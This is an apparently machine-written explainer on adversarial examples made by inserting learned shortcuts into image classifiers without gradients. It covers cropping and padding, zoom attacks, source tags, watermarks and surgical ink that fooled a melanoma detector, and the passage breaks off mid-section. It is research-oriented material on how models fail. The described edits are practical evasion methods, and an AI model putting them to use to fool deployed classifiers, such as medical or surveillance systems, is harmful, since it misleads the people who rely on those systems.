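# Adversarial examples made by inserting learned shortcuts, without gradients

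## What a shortcut edit is and how it differs from a gradient attack

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "ship". Engineers make one by feeding labelled pictures to a neural network and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers mostly match the labels. Classifiers for sound and text work the same way. An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give a wrong answer. The best-known ones come from gradient attacks, in which the attacker uses calculus to find how each pixel affects the model's error, then changes the pixels slightly to increase that error.

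A shortcut edit adds a feature that the model has learned to associate with another class, without using gradients. Training data often contain something that accompanies a class without defining it, such as the grass in most photographs of cows. If a model has come to rely on the grass, putting grass under a camel may make it answer "cow", although people still see a camel.

### How a classifier comes to rely on a shortcut

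Training changes a model's weights to reduce its average loss over a set of labelled examples. The loss on each example is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from the label. It doesn't depend on why an answer was right, so the model can lower it by using any feature that predicts the label, even one unrelated to what the label means.

In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network of three fully connected layers to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout. When the team removed the link between shape and position, accuracy fell to chance, because the network had learned a rule about position. Shape is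 the obvious rule to people, but position solves the training task just as well. Counting white pixels would also solve it, since the moons were smaller.

Early success with a spurious feature also makes a network less likely to learn better ones. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains that once the spurious feature gives confident, correct answers on most examples, the loss on those examples flattens out. They then do little to move the weights towards the features that define the class, and the network overfits to the few examples where the spurious feature fails.

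*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. The inputs are strings of d entries, each +1 or −1. The true label depends only on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone reveals it. The third entry plays no part in this rule but agrees with the label in all but a small share λ of the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent learns the third entry first, exponentially fast, which suppresses learning of the real rule. The trained network is right on almost every example where the third entry agrees with the label and wrong on almost every example where it disagrees.

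A shortcut edit follows directly from that theorem. Flipping the third entry of an input that the network gets right leaves the true label the same but almost always changes the network's answer. The proof requires the exceptions to become rarer as d grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar offer preliminary evidence that, when the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns the real rule too, without forgetting the spurious one.

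### Core features, spurious features and the condition for success

A core feature is part of what defines a class, like the shape of an animal. A spurious feature goes with a class in the training data but does not define it. In *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026) describe a spurious feature as one that provides information about the label beyond what the core feature provides during training, but not once the model is in use. A shortcut is a spurious feature that the trained model relies on.

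Many researchers treat "spurious" and "shortcut" as synonyms, and Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, found no single formal definition in the field. They describe three complementary approaches. The first treats a shortcut as a feature that fails when the data change, the second as a feature with no causal tie to the label, and the third as a feature that small adversarial changes can break. The third would count the faint pixel patterns of gradient attacks as shortcuts, though researchers separately dispute whether adversarial examples are features or bugs. The edits in this report use features that a person can name.

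Write f for the model, x for an input, y for its correct label and s for a spurious feature. Let c* be some other class, the target class. The feature s is associated with c* when

P(c* | s) > P(c*)

in the training data, that is, when inputs containing s belong to c* more often than inputs in general do. If half the training pictures in the toy task show stars, P(star) is 1/2, while P(star | object at the top right) is 1.

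Let T_s be an edit that adds s to an input. For a moon at the top left, T_s would slide it to the top right. The edit succeeds on x when all of the following hold:

- f(x) = y
- f(T_s(x)) = c*
- people still label T_s(x) as y

An edit counts as a success only if the model classified the original picture correctly. Otherwise, as Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) observe in *SCOOTER*, an attacker could leave a misclassified picture untouched and claim a success. They also exclude pictures with more than one defensible label, because a model that moves from one valid answer to another hasn't been fooled.

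The middle condition makes the edit targeted, meaning that the model must answer with the class whose feature the attacker inserted. An untargeted edit only has to produce some wrong class. Its success is weaker evidence about shortcuts because a model may fail on damaged input for many reasons, whereas a consistent change to c* suggests that s is the cause. The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose label changes as intended.

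The condition about people separates a model error from a real change of class. If someone pastes a large dog over most of a ship, "dog" is a reasonable label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, 2018) could use the human label of the clean image as the reference because its perturbations were small enough to preserve the class. A visible edit may change the class, so a person has to look at the edited image.

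The edit doesn't have to be invisible. For the attacks they study, Fazlija and colleagues do require that people, on average, rate the edited images as hardly more modified than the originals. All six attacks failed this requirement in their tests with 346 participants. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term "adversarial example", says the change doesn't have to be small or imperceptible. He also warns that human labels only approximate the truth, which matters most when people also find the classes hard to tell apart.

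### Why association does not prove use

The inequality above describes only the data, not f. In the star and moon task, position predicts the label perfectly, but Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut because it applies the same filters at every position. An attacker would therefore have had no position shortcut to exploit in such a network.

How much a network relies on a feature depends on how easily it can extract the feature, as well as how well the feature predicts the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call these properties availability and predictivity, and varied them separately in synthetic data. Their core feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but networks relied more on a less predictive feature when it was amplified strongly enough. In a version with pictures,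 the standard network ResNet-18 favoured whichever feature covered more pixels. Timing seems to matter too. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), models relied on a texture that was highly predictive early in training, and did better on conflicting images when the same texture was visible but less predictive.

Researchers can misidentify even a well-known shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues reported that networks largely ignore overall shape and rely on texture, so they classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in a controlled way instead of setting them against each other, and found that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. An attacker who trusted the earlier account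 might insert the wrong feature.

The only way to settle whether a model uses a feature is to change that feature. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) remove a visual cue from an image, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how far the model's score for its original answer drops. Their test doesn't require the label to change, since a cue can affect the score without determining the label. A shortcut edit is a stricter test because it must change the label, so the added feature has to outweigh whatever core features remain in the image.

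Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, written for the research agency of the US intelligence community, use a measure that covers a whole set of inputs. They define a "natural vulnerability" as a feature of the input that changes the predicted label when altered, while the true class stays the same. Their example is a model that sorts aerial photographs by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so a base could build one and pass for a school. With M = 1 for an error and M = 0 otherwise, the effect of changing an attribute Z from z′ to z within class y is

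E[M | Z = z, Y = y] − E[M | Z = z′, Y = y].

This compares the error rates of photographs that already differ in Z. The difference equals the effect of changing Z only if Z is independent of the image's other attributes, which Reese and colleagues assume. Editing the photograph removes the need for that assumption but introduces side effects.

### One gradient step

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss of a model with weights θ on input x with correct label y. The attacker computes

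x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓ J contains one number per pixel, the rate at which the loss would rise if that pixel got brighter. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes it in one backward pass through the network. The sign function keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. Every pixel then gets brighter or darker by the same small amount ε, whichever raises the loss.

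A change this small works because its effects add up across pixels. Suppose a linear model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and sums the results. If the weights have average size m, moving each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the sum by εmn. The total grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has no effect on average because its contributions cancel. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Goodfellow and colleagues changed the GoogLeNet network's answer with ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, one simple classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong.

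Elsayed and colleagues note that people find no meaningful structure in the pattern a gradient attack produces, even when it is magnified, and nobody could describe it in words. A shortcut edit is usually plain to see, and the instructions for making it fit in a sentence, such as "move the moon to the top right". One person can tell them to another, who can then carry them out without knowing the model's weights or computing a derivative. However, Elsayed and colleagues also point out that some gradient-made patterns begin to look like the target class when they must work from many viewpoints or on several models. One such patch, which makes models output "toaster", looks somewhat like a toaster.

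### Four steps common to all shortcut edits

The cases differ in medium and in detail, but the procedure stays the same.

1. Suspect a shortcut, from knowledge of the training data or from the model's behaviour.
2. Insert the feature into inputs of another class that the model classifies correctly.
3. Check that people still give the edited inputs their original label.
4. Repeat the test with a control edit, which disturbs the input as much as the shortcut edit does but does not carry the shortcut.

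A shortcut edit should be compared with a control edit, because a pasted patch hides part of the object and adds sharp edges, and either could cause errors in a model that has learned no shortcut. The relevant measure is how far the success rate of the shortcut edit exceeds that of the control. Reese and colleagues compared patches optimised to cause errors in traffic-sign classifiers with plain black patches, random noise and pictures of unfamiliar signs. Black and noise patches in the background had no effect at any size. On the sign itself, small patches of noise or of an unfamiliar sign almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time, but small black patches sometimes did better, so covering part of the sign had an effect of its own. Elsayed and colleagues used a neater control for their gradient attack. They turned the perturbation upside down before adding it, which left its statistics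 nearly unchanged.

Finding a shortcut and inserting it are separate steps, and either can be done with or without gradients. An edit is made "without gradients" if inserting the shortcut needs none, even if finding it did. Someone might find a candidate shortcut, such as the grass, by looking through the training photographs. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes programs that search for a small, meaningful change to an image that flips the label. When set to turn "not smiling" into "smiling", one such program left the mouth alone and made a watermark more opaque, a hint that the classifier may have relied on the watermark. With that hint, a person can darken the watermark using only an image editor. Someone who guessed the shortcut could still use gradients to choose the best place for it.

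### Fooling images and backdoors

An attack can avoid gradients and still not be a shortcut edit. One example is fooling images, in which people see no object but which a classifier labels with high confidence. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) makes them from a black canvas. Its program sets one colour value of a random pixel to a random level, keeps the change if the model's confidence in the target class rises, and repeats this up to 50,000 times. For ResNet-50, median confidence reached 98% with only 1.25% of the pixels altered. The procedure needs the model's output scores and no derivatives. But the success condition requires a correct label y that the model predicts before the edit and people still see afterwards. A black canvas has no such label, so the condition cannot apply.

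Shortcut edits resemble backdoor attacks more closely than gradient attacks. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines a backdoor attack as one in which the attacker tampers with a small fraction of the training set, for example by stamping a red square on some pictures and labelling them "dog". The trained model behaves normally until a picture contains the square. A shortcut edit instead exploits an association that nobody planted on purpose. The two can look identical at the moment of attack, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no test can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assumptions about the data. They made hats a trigger for "cat" by pasting them onto cats in ImageNet's training pictures and leaving the labels correct.

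Their examples of natural triggers work without tampering. A tennis ball pushes ImageNet models towards "tennis ball", and antlers push models trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 towards "deer". Neither fits the strict definition of a shortcut edit, since antlers belong to deer and a pasted tennis ball is still a tennis ball. Some researchers call such weaknesses "natural backdoors", as *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) does. Reese and colleagues avoid the word "trojan" for them because it implies intent. They also found that the planted triggers in their traffic-sign models worked almost every time, while the patches they optimised against clean models were less reliable.

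## Cropping and padding that imitate a camera distance

The farther an object is from the camera, the smaller it appears in the photograph. In the simple camera model that *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (2019) uses,

size in the image = focal length × real size / distance.

Doubling the camera's distance from an object halves the object's size in the image, and so does zooming out to half the focal length. Let r be the share of the frame's width that the object fills. If photographers usually shoot one class from close up and another from afar, r predicts the label and can become a shortcut.

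An attacker can change r without taking a new photograph. Cropping removes the outer part of the picture, so the object fills more of what remains and r rises. Padding adds a blank border, so r falls. Software then resizes the result to the network's fixed input size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the object looks as if the camera had moved closer or farther away.

Object size varies with class in real image collections. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the average object covers 1.5% of the image's area in the class "swimming trunks" and 85.6% in "spider web". *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives averages of 12% for volleyballs and 68% for red foxes. Size therefore helps predict the label in ImageNet, whether or not a trained network uses it.

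### A constructed example

The classifier in this example is invented. Suppose that its training photographs show cats mostly in close-ups and foxes mostly from far away. Its score for "fox", called a logit, is

logit = 2c + 10(0.5 − r),

where c is −1 for a cat's shape and +1 for a fox's. A positive logit means "fox" and a negative one means "cat". The probability of "fox" is 1/(1 + e^(−logit)). Shape moves the logit by 2 in either direction, while size can move it by up to 5.

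| Picture | r | From shape | From size | Logit | Probability of "fox" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat, original | 0.8 | −2 | −3 | −5 | 0.7% |
| Cat, padded | 0.2 | −2 | +3 | +1 | 73% |
| Fox, original | 0.2 | +2 | +3 | +5 | 99.3% |
| Fox, cropped | 0.8 | +2 | −3 | −1 | 27% |

To pad the cat photograph, the attacker places it in the middle of a blank canvas four times as wide and high. The cat's shape hasn't changed, but the classifier now labels it "fox". The label flips at r = 0.3, where the contributions of shape and size cancel. To crop the fox photograph, the attacker keeps a window around the fox that is a quarter of the original width. The fox's label flips at r = 0.7. Both edits are targeted, and the attacker only has to know which class photographers shoot from close up.

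The outcome depends on how heavily the classifier weighs size. If the 10 in the formula were a 5, the padded cat would score −0.5, a 38% probability of "fox", and would keep its label even though the classifier still used size.

### Zoom attacks on photographs

Hu and Shi (2022), in *Adversarial Zoom Lens*, attacked classifiers by changing only the zoom. They imagine an attacker who has fitted an automatic zoom lens to a self-driving car's camera. They try zoom factors, generally from 0.5 to 5.4 in steps of 0.1, and record the model's confidence in the correct label at each one. They keep the factor that gives the lowest confidence, and the attack succeeds if the model misclassifies the image at that zoom. The attacker needs the model's confidence scores but not its weights or gradients.

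With stored images, Hu and Shi could only zoom in, by cropping. They tested six models, each on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 33.7% of the photographs for ResNet50, 36.0% for DenseNet, 40.5% for VGG19, 40.6% for GoogLeNet, 41.7% for MobileNet v2 and 51.0% for AlexNet, the oldest of the six.

For physical tests, they photographed objects with a mobile phone and classified the photos with ResNet50. It labelled a rubbish bin "laptop" at 1.4× zoom and "shopping cart" at 1.5×. They also photographed a stop sign from 6, 9 and 12 metres, at three angles each, and counted "street sign" as the correct answer. From 6 metres, the model was right from every angle at normal zoom and wrong from every angle at 0.8× and below. From 9 and 12 metres, it was already wrong at normal zoom, so errors at those distances do not count as successful attacks. Zooming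 in corrected the answer.

These results suggest that recognition depends on the sign's size in the frame, since distance made little difference once the zoom compensated for it. When the camera faced the sign directly, the model first recognised it at 0.9× from 6 metres, 1.2× from 9 metres and 1.5× from 12 metres. Dividing zoom by distance gives 0.15, 0.13 and 0.125, so the sign was nearly the same size each time. Zooming out also brings more scenery into the picture. At 0.5×, the model labelled the picture "lakeside" in six of the nine positions, which suggests that it was classifying the surroundings. Hu and Shi expect people to still see a street sign in such pictures, but they don't report testing this.

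The attack is untargeted, so it does not show that the zoom imitated the usual camera distance of a particular class. One could look for this by comparing the object's new size with the average size of objects in the class the model wrongly chose, but Hu and Shi do not report doing so.

The errors Hu and Shi found also come and go, which a simple distance shortcut would not produce. In the constructed example, the label changes once as r rises or falls. When Hu and Shi enlarged a photograph of a snail in equal steps, ResNet50 classified it as "isopod" (a small crustacean), "snail", "isopod", "snail" and then "leaf beetle". They conclude that the boundaries between classes lie close together, so a slight change can cross one. They also suggest that each class's training photographs covered only a limited range of distances. That would make an object at an unfamiliar size harder to recognise,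 but not make it look like any particular class.

### The best of 324 framings

Zooming can correct errors as well as cause them. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) resized each test image to 36 scales, with the shorter side ranging from 10 to 1,024 pixels. At each scale they cropped a 224-by-224-pixel square around each of nine points, giving 324 framings per image. They padded the resized image with zeros where it was too small to fill the square.

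The vision transformer ViT-B/32 classified 82.59% of ImageNet images correctly with the standard single crop, and 98.91% correctly with at least one of the 324 framings. The corresponding figures for AlexNet were 61.76% and 93.48%.

Nobody could obtain 98.91% accuracy in practice, because the model may give many different answers across the 324 framings, and only someone who already knows the label can pick out the correct one. Extra attempts also raise the score by chance. Taesiri and colleagues put the score of random guessing at 32.4%, which is what 324 different guesses among 1,000 classes would achieve. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs with only 200 classes, guessing would reach 100%, above the 78.03% that ViT-B/32 scored.

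Most of the gain on ImageNet is not due to chance. When Taesiri and colleagues kept only the 36 most useful framings, ViT-B/32 classified 97.88% of the images correctly in at least one of them, while guessing would reach 3.6%. They chose those framings after seeing which ones worked, so even the 97.88% is somewhat optimistic.

In their success rates, Hu and Shi count an image if any zoom factor gives a wrong answer, whereas Taesiri and colleagues count it if any framing gives the right one. A photograph like the snail would count in both. It is fair for an attacker to use the correct label in the search, since an attacker normally knows what the picture shows. But neither figure measures how often an arbitrary change of zoom changes the predicted label.

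### Object size and background

Cropping and padding usually change an object's size and its surroundings together. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, varied the two separately. They cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and used an inpainting program to fill the holes with plausible scenery. They then pasted each object back at a width of 56, 84 or 112 pixels in a 224-pixel frame, either in the centre or in the top right corner. The background was either the object's own or a random one from ImageNet.

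The table shows the share of images that two networks classified correctly when the object was in the centre. On the ordinary photographs, ResNet-50 scored 80.20% and the newer ConvNeXt-Base scored 85.86%.

| Object width | ResNet-50, own background | ResNet-50, random background | ConvNeXt-Base, own background | ConvNeXt-Base, random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 pixels | 72.43% | 55.85% | 79.82% | 67.43% |
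| 84 pixels | 62.19% | 23.37% | 74.42% | 50.81% |
| 56 pixels | 45.79% | 11.83% | 59.62% | 20.15% |

The effects of object size and background compound. Shrinking the object from 112 to 56 pixels lowered ResNet-50's score by about 27 points on the original background and 44 on a random one. Changing the background lowered it by about 17 points when the object was large and 34 when it was small. Position mattered less, since moving the object to the corner of the original background lowered the score by 2 points at 112 pixels and 9 at 56. Fatima and colleagues attribute ConvNeXt-Base's better scores to its training, which included many alterations of the images.

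The background also helps explain which wrong label the network gives. In one picture, a small stick insect stood in an outdoor scene, and a network trained on ImageNet called it a "whiptail", a kind of lizard. Fatima and colleagues found that most of the training photographs of whiptails had similar surroundings. In terms of the constructed example, shrinking the object seems to reduce the weight on its shape, so that the background determines the label. If the network had instead learned a true distance shortcut, the small size itself would count in favour of "whiptail".

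The worst results came from backgrounds that a network could classify without the object, such as scenes with canoes or basketball courts. When a dog or box turtle was pasted into the corner of these backgrounds at 56 pixels, ResNet-50 got none of the pictures right.

*Scene recognition with CNNs* (2018) tested two networks on objects with the background removed, and both still did worse as the objects shrank, so background is not the whole explanation. A smaller object covers fewer pixels and so shows less detail.

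Li and colleagues used ImageNet-A to measure how much of the gain from cropping comes from removing the background and how much from enlarging the object. The dataset consists of photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, and the ResNet-50 that the team tested scored 0% on them. Volunteers cropped each photograph to the object. When the team enlarged the crops to the standard input size, accuracy rose to 25.17%. When the team instead kept each crop close to the object's original size, for example by using an input of 112 by 112 pixels for an object of 107 by 73, accuracy was 16.94%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from removing the background, and the rest from enlarging the object.

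This division is approximate. The photographs were selected to have a starting score of zero, so the score could only rise, and almost any change to them might have produced part of the gain. The comparison between the two kinds of crop is less affected, since both start from the same cropped photographs.

### Failures without a distance bias

Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, found that networks fail on altered framings even when training has not tied each class to a usual camera distance. Such a tie is therefore not the only cause of the failures.

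The training set had about half a million images, rendered by computer from three-dimensional models of objects in 11 categories. The program chose each image's camera distance at random from the same range for every category and kept the background constant, so neither could be used to predict the label. All objects also had the same surface material.

Their method, CMA-Search, starts from an image that the network classifies correctly and looks for a nearby camera position that causes an error. As an evolution strategy, it tries a group of positions, favours those that come closest to causing an error and samples the next group around them. It uses no gradients and stays within the range of positions that the training images covered. For a ResNet18, it found an error in 71% of cases, after moving the camera by an average of 1.83% of the available range. An earlier version of the paper,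 *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), reports errors in 85 to 86% of cases for three vision transformers, with average moves of less than 1.4%. Changing the lighting instead of the camera position caused errors in 42% of cases for the ResNet18.

Madan and colleagues present this as evidence against biased data as the cause of such failures. The earlier version favours the explanation that many images lie close to the true boundary between classes, so a network that places the boundary slightly wrong will misclassify some of them. This would also fit the flickering labels that Hu and Shi saw.

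The result shows that a network can fail after a camera move without having learned a distance shortcut, but not that networks fail to use distance when the training data tie it to a class. CMA-Search changed the camera's whole position, so the viewing angle varied along with the distance. The moves were also tiny compared with the fourfold change in the constructed example, and any wrong answer counted as a success. The task was hard for these networks even before the search, and the ResNet classified only 75% of ordinary test images correctly.

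### Control edits for cropping and padding

Padding and cropping change more than r. After the software resizes a padded photograph, the object has less detail, and the picture has a blank area and a sharp edge where the photograph ends. Cropping removes background, and it may cut off part of the object or move an off-centre object to the middle. Enlarging a crop from a small image adds blur, but a crop from a large photograph may give the network more detail than before.

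Each of these changes could alter the label by itself. The control edits below, shown for the padded cat, would separate their effects from the effect of r.

| Possible cause | Control edit | Result if r is the real cause |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of detail | Shrink the photograph to a quarter of its width, then enlarge it again without a border | The label stays "cat" |
| Blank surroundings | Cut out the cat and place it on a blank canvas at r = 0.8 | The label stays "cat" |
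| Colour or edge of the border | Repeat the padding with black, grey and a blurred extension of the scene | Every version becomes "fox" |
| Background | Keep one background and change only the size of the cat | The label becomes "fox" below r = 0.3 |
| General damage | Pad a close-up of a fox by the same factor | The model becomes more confident in "fox" |

The last control is particularly informative because a distance shortcut and general damage lead to opposite results. In the constructed example, a fox at r = 0.8 has a logit of −1, so the classifier mislabels it as a cat. Padding the image to r = 0.2 raises the logit to +5, and the classifier labels the fox correctly. Padding would not correct the label if it only made animals harder to recognise.

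The work on real photographs uses only some of these controls. Fatima and colleagues held the background fixed, but they pasted each object in as a rectangular box, which kept a little of its old surroundings and added a sharp edge. Their small objects also had less detail than their large ones. Li and colleagues controlled for size when they removed the background.

### Experiments that tie size to a class

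No published experiment seems to have made camera distance predict a class in a set of photographs, then cropped or padded other photographs to make a model trained on that set predict that class. The closest experiments use simple drawings and digits, and vary the object's size directly.

Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on coloured shapes in three classes. In the training images, each class had its own size, shape, colour and orientation, so any one of these features was enough to identify the class. They then tested the networks on objects that mixed these features, such as one with the size of class 1, the shape of class 2 and the colour of class 3, to see which feature determined the predicted class. The networks relied on colour far more than on any other feature. When colour was removed as a clue, they relied most on size,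 ahead of shape.

Their explanation is that networks prefer features that are simple to compute. For each feature, they looked for the smallest version of one network that could learn to sort the images by that feature. That version had about 1,200 parameters for colour, 4,600 for size and 17,600 for shape.

This comes close to a targeted shortcut edit, because giving an object the size of class 1 tends to produce the answer "class 1". But the training data made size and shape equally valid definitions of the class, so the mixtures had no correct label. The researchers also generated new images instead of editing ones the network had classified correctly.

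Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2022), in *OccamNets*, trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. In 95% of the training images, the digit's size matched its class. Five other features, including the digit's colour and the background texture, were just as closely tied to the class. None of these links held in the test images. ResNet-18 recognised 87.2% of the test digits that happened to have the usual size for their class and 31.3% of the others. This 56-point gap was the largest for any of the six features, followed by colour at 46 points.

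The network had clearly learned to depend on size, even though the digit's shape would have been enough. Shrestha and colleagues do not report which wrong answers the network gave, so we don't know whether it classified a "3" at the usual size of a "7" as a "7".

A network's preference for size also depends on how much the sizes differ. *DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) is a set of tests in which researchers can tie any one of six features, including size, to another. Its largest objects are only about twice as wide as its smallest. Eulig and colleagues caution that they chose the categories for each feature by intuition, so their results cannot establish which features make the strongest shortcuts in general. The same caution applies to the rankings by Scimeca and colleagues and by Shrestha and colleagues.

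A direct test with photographs would need two networks. Researchers would train the first on cats at r near 0.8 and foxes at r near 0.2, with the same kinds of background for both. They would train the second on the same animals with their sizes balanced across the two classes. They would then pad new pictures of cats and compare how often each network labels them "fox". Blur and borders would affect both networks, so a much higher rate in the first would point to a learned link between distance and class.

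Evidence from current vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, is mixed and concerns numerical estimates rather than class labels. *Ill-Posed by Design* (2026) tested 12 such models on pictured objects at their original size, then enlarged to 1.4 times or reduced to 0.6 times that size. Enlarging the object changed little. Reducing it lowered accuracy by about 3 to 6 percentage points in five models, but only two models gave lower estimates as the object shrank. For the others, the smaller size caused errors without shifting the estimates in a consistent direction.

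*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) found a more consistent effect when models judged which of two objects was farther away. Accuracy fell when the farther object looked larger than the nearer one. Additional training raised average accuracy but often made the Molmo and NVILA model families depend more on size. Those models had learned to infer distance from size, whereas a classifier with a distance shortcut would use size to infer what the object is.

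## Source tags, ink marks and image borders

Resizing an object also changes its sharpness and surroundings, which makes it hard to tell what caused an error. Adding a small mark in a corner does not change the object. Photographers, doctors and image software add such marks, sometimes more often to one class than to others.

### The source tag on horse pictures

Pascal VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs for testing whether programs can recognise 20 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and boats. About a fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag (a small copyright mark) at the bottom or in the bottom left corner.

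Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, examined two classifiers for these classes. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures local patterns of light and dark in a grey version of the photograph, summarises them for the whole picture and for seven parts of it, and computes a weighted sum for each class. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on ImageNet. Average precision on horses, which measures how well a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was similar for the two, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. The test pictures had the same tags as the training pictures, so relying on the tag did not lower the score.

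The team then used layer-wise relevance propagation, which makes a heatmap of a picture by dividing the classifier's output among the pixels. The network's heatmaps were brightest on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were often brightest on the tag. The team used a program to group the heatmaps of all the horse pictures and found four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier. One relied on the horse and rider, another on hurdles and similar surroundings, and two on the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide ones.

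When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer detected a horse, but the network's prediction stayed the same. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, in which the Fisher vector classifier correctly detected no horse. After they pasted in the tag, the classifier detected one.

They offer two reasons why only the older classifier learned the tag. That classifier scores each part of the picture separately, so it can give a lot of weight to a mark that often appears in the same place. The Pascal training set is also small and lacks variety, whereas the network had learned from the much larger ImageNet, which includes zebras and sorrel horses.

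Researchers call this kind of behaviour "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to understand human language. Hans had learned to read his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer without seeing a face, according to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024).

### What the insertion added to the heatmap

The team used the heatmap to find the tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. A heatmap divides one picture's score among its parts but does not predict the score of a different picture. The classifier no longer recognized that particular horse when the tag was cut out. Pasting the tag beside a car made the classifier answer "horse" with no horse in the picture, which is the effect an attacker needs to know about.

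The car example is a single demonstration, so it gives no success rate. The untagged version of the same picture rules out the meadow as the sole cause, but pasting any text into the corner might have had the same effect. Putting an unrelated line of text in the same place would test this.

Heatmaps also cannot highlight a mark that is missing. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, put a red square in the bottom right corner of training pictures of sheep, then trained a network to tell sheep from cows. The network often labelled sheep without the square "cow". Grad-CAM, a popular heatmap method, mainly highlighted the sheep in one such picture, which gave no hint of the cause. Bacha and George found the cause by identifying the training pictures that had most influenced the answer, and then the pixels that mattered in those pictures. Most of these pixels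 were in the red square.

### Surgical ink on moles

Winkler and colleagues tested a neural network that recognises melanoma, a skin cancer, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019). The network was approved as a medical device for the European market and had been trained on more than 120,000 magnified photographs of skin.

The team photographed 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas) with and without ink from a violet surgical marker. They then cropped the ink out of the marked photographs by hand, which gave them three sets of images of the same lesions.

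| Photographs | Melanomas recognised | Benign moles recognised | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 95.7% | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 100% | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped to the lesion | 100% | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The network mistook 17 of the 107 benign moles for melanomas without ink, 58 with ink and 3 after cropping. Ink beside the mole therefore changed the result to "melanoma" for at least 41 of the 90 correctly classified moles, an attack success rate of at least about 46%. The edit was made on the skin, before the picture was taken.

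The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen mole. It fell only slightly because the melanomas had ink too, so most of them still scored higher than the moles. It would probably fall much more if only the moles had ink.

Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink was more common around melanomas in the training photographs, which may have taught the network to associate the two. Heatmaps also linked the false alarms to the ink. Comparing marked and unmarked photographs gives strong evidence that ink raises the melanoma score, but it does not show whether the effect is specific to this ink. Testing marks in another colour would help answer that.

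The cropped photographs are a less precise control. The network recognised more moles in them than in the photographs that never had ink, so cropping must have done more than remove the marks, since it also removes other surroundings and makes the lesion fill more of the frame.

### Chinese watermarks and "carton"

Several ImageNet classes contain photographs with a watermark of Chinese characters, usually in the centre. One of these classes is "carton", and *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes how the network VGG16 uses the characters to recognise the class.

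Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, looked for the same weakness in 20 ImageNet networks. They added a string of seven random characters at a random position in each of 998 photographs. They made four versions, with Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and with numerals. For each class, they measured how reliably its score separated the marked photographs from the originals.

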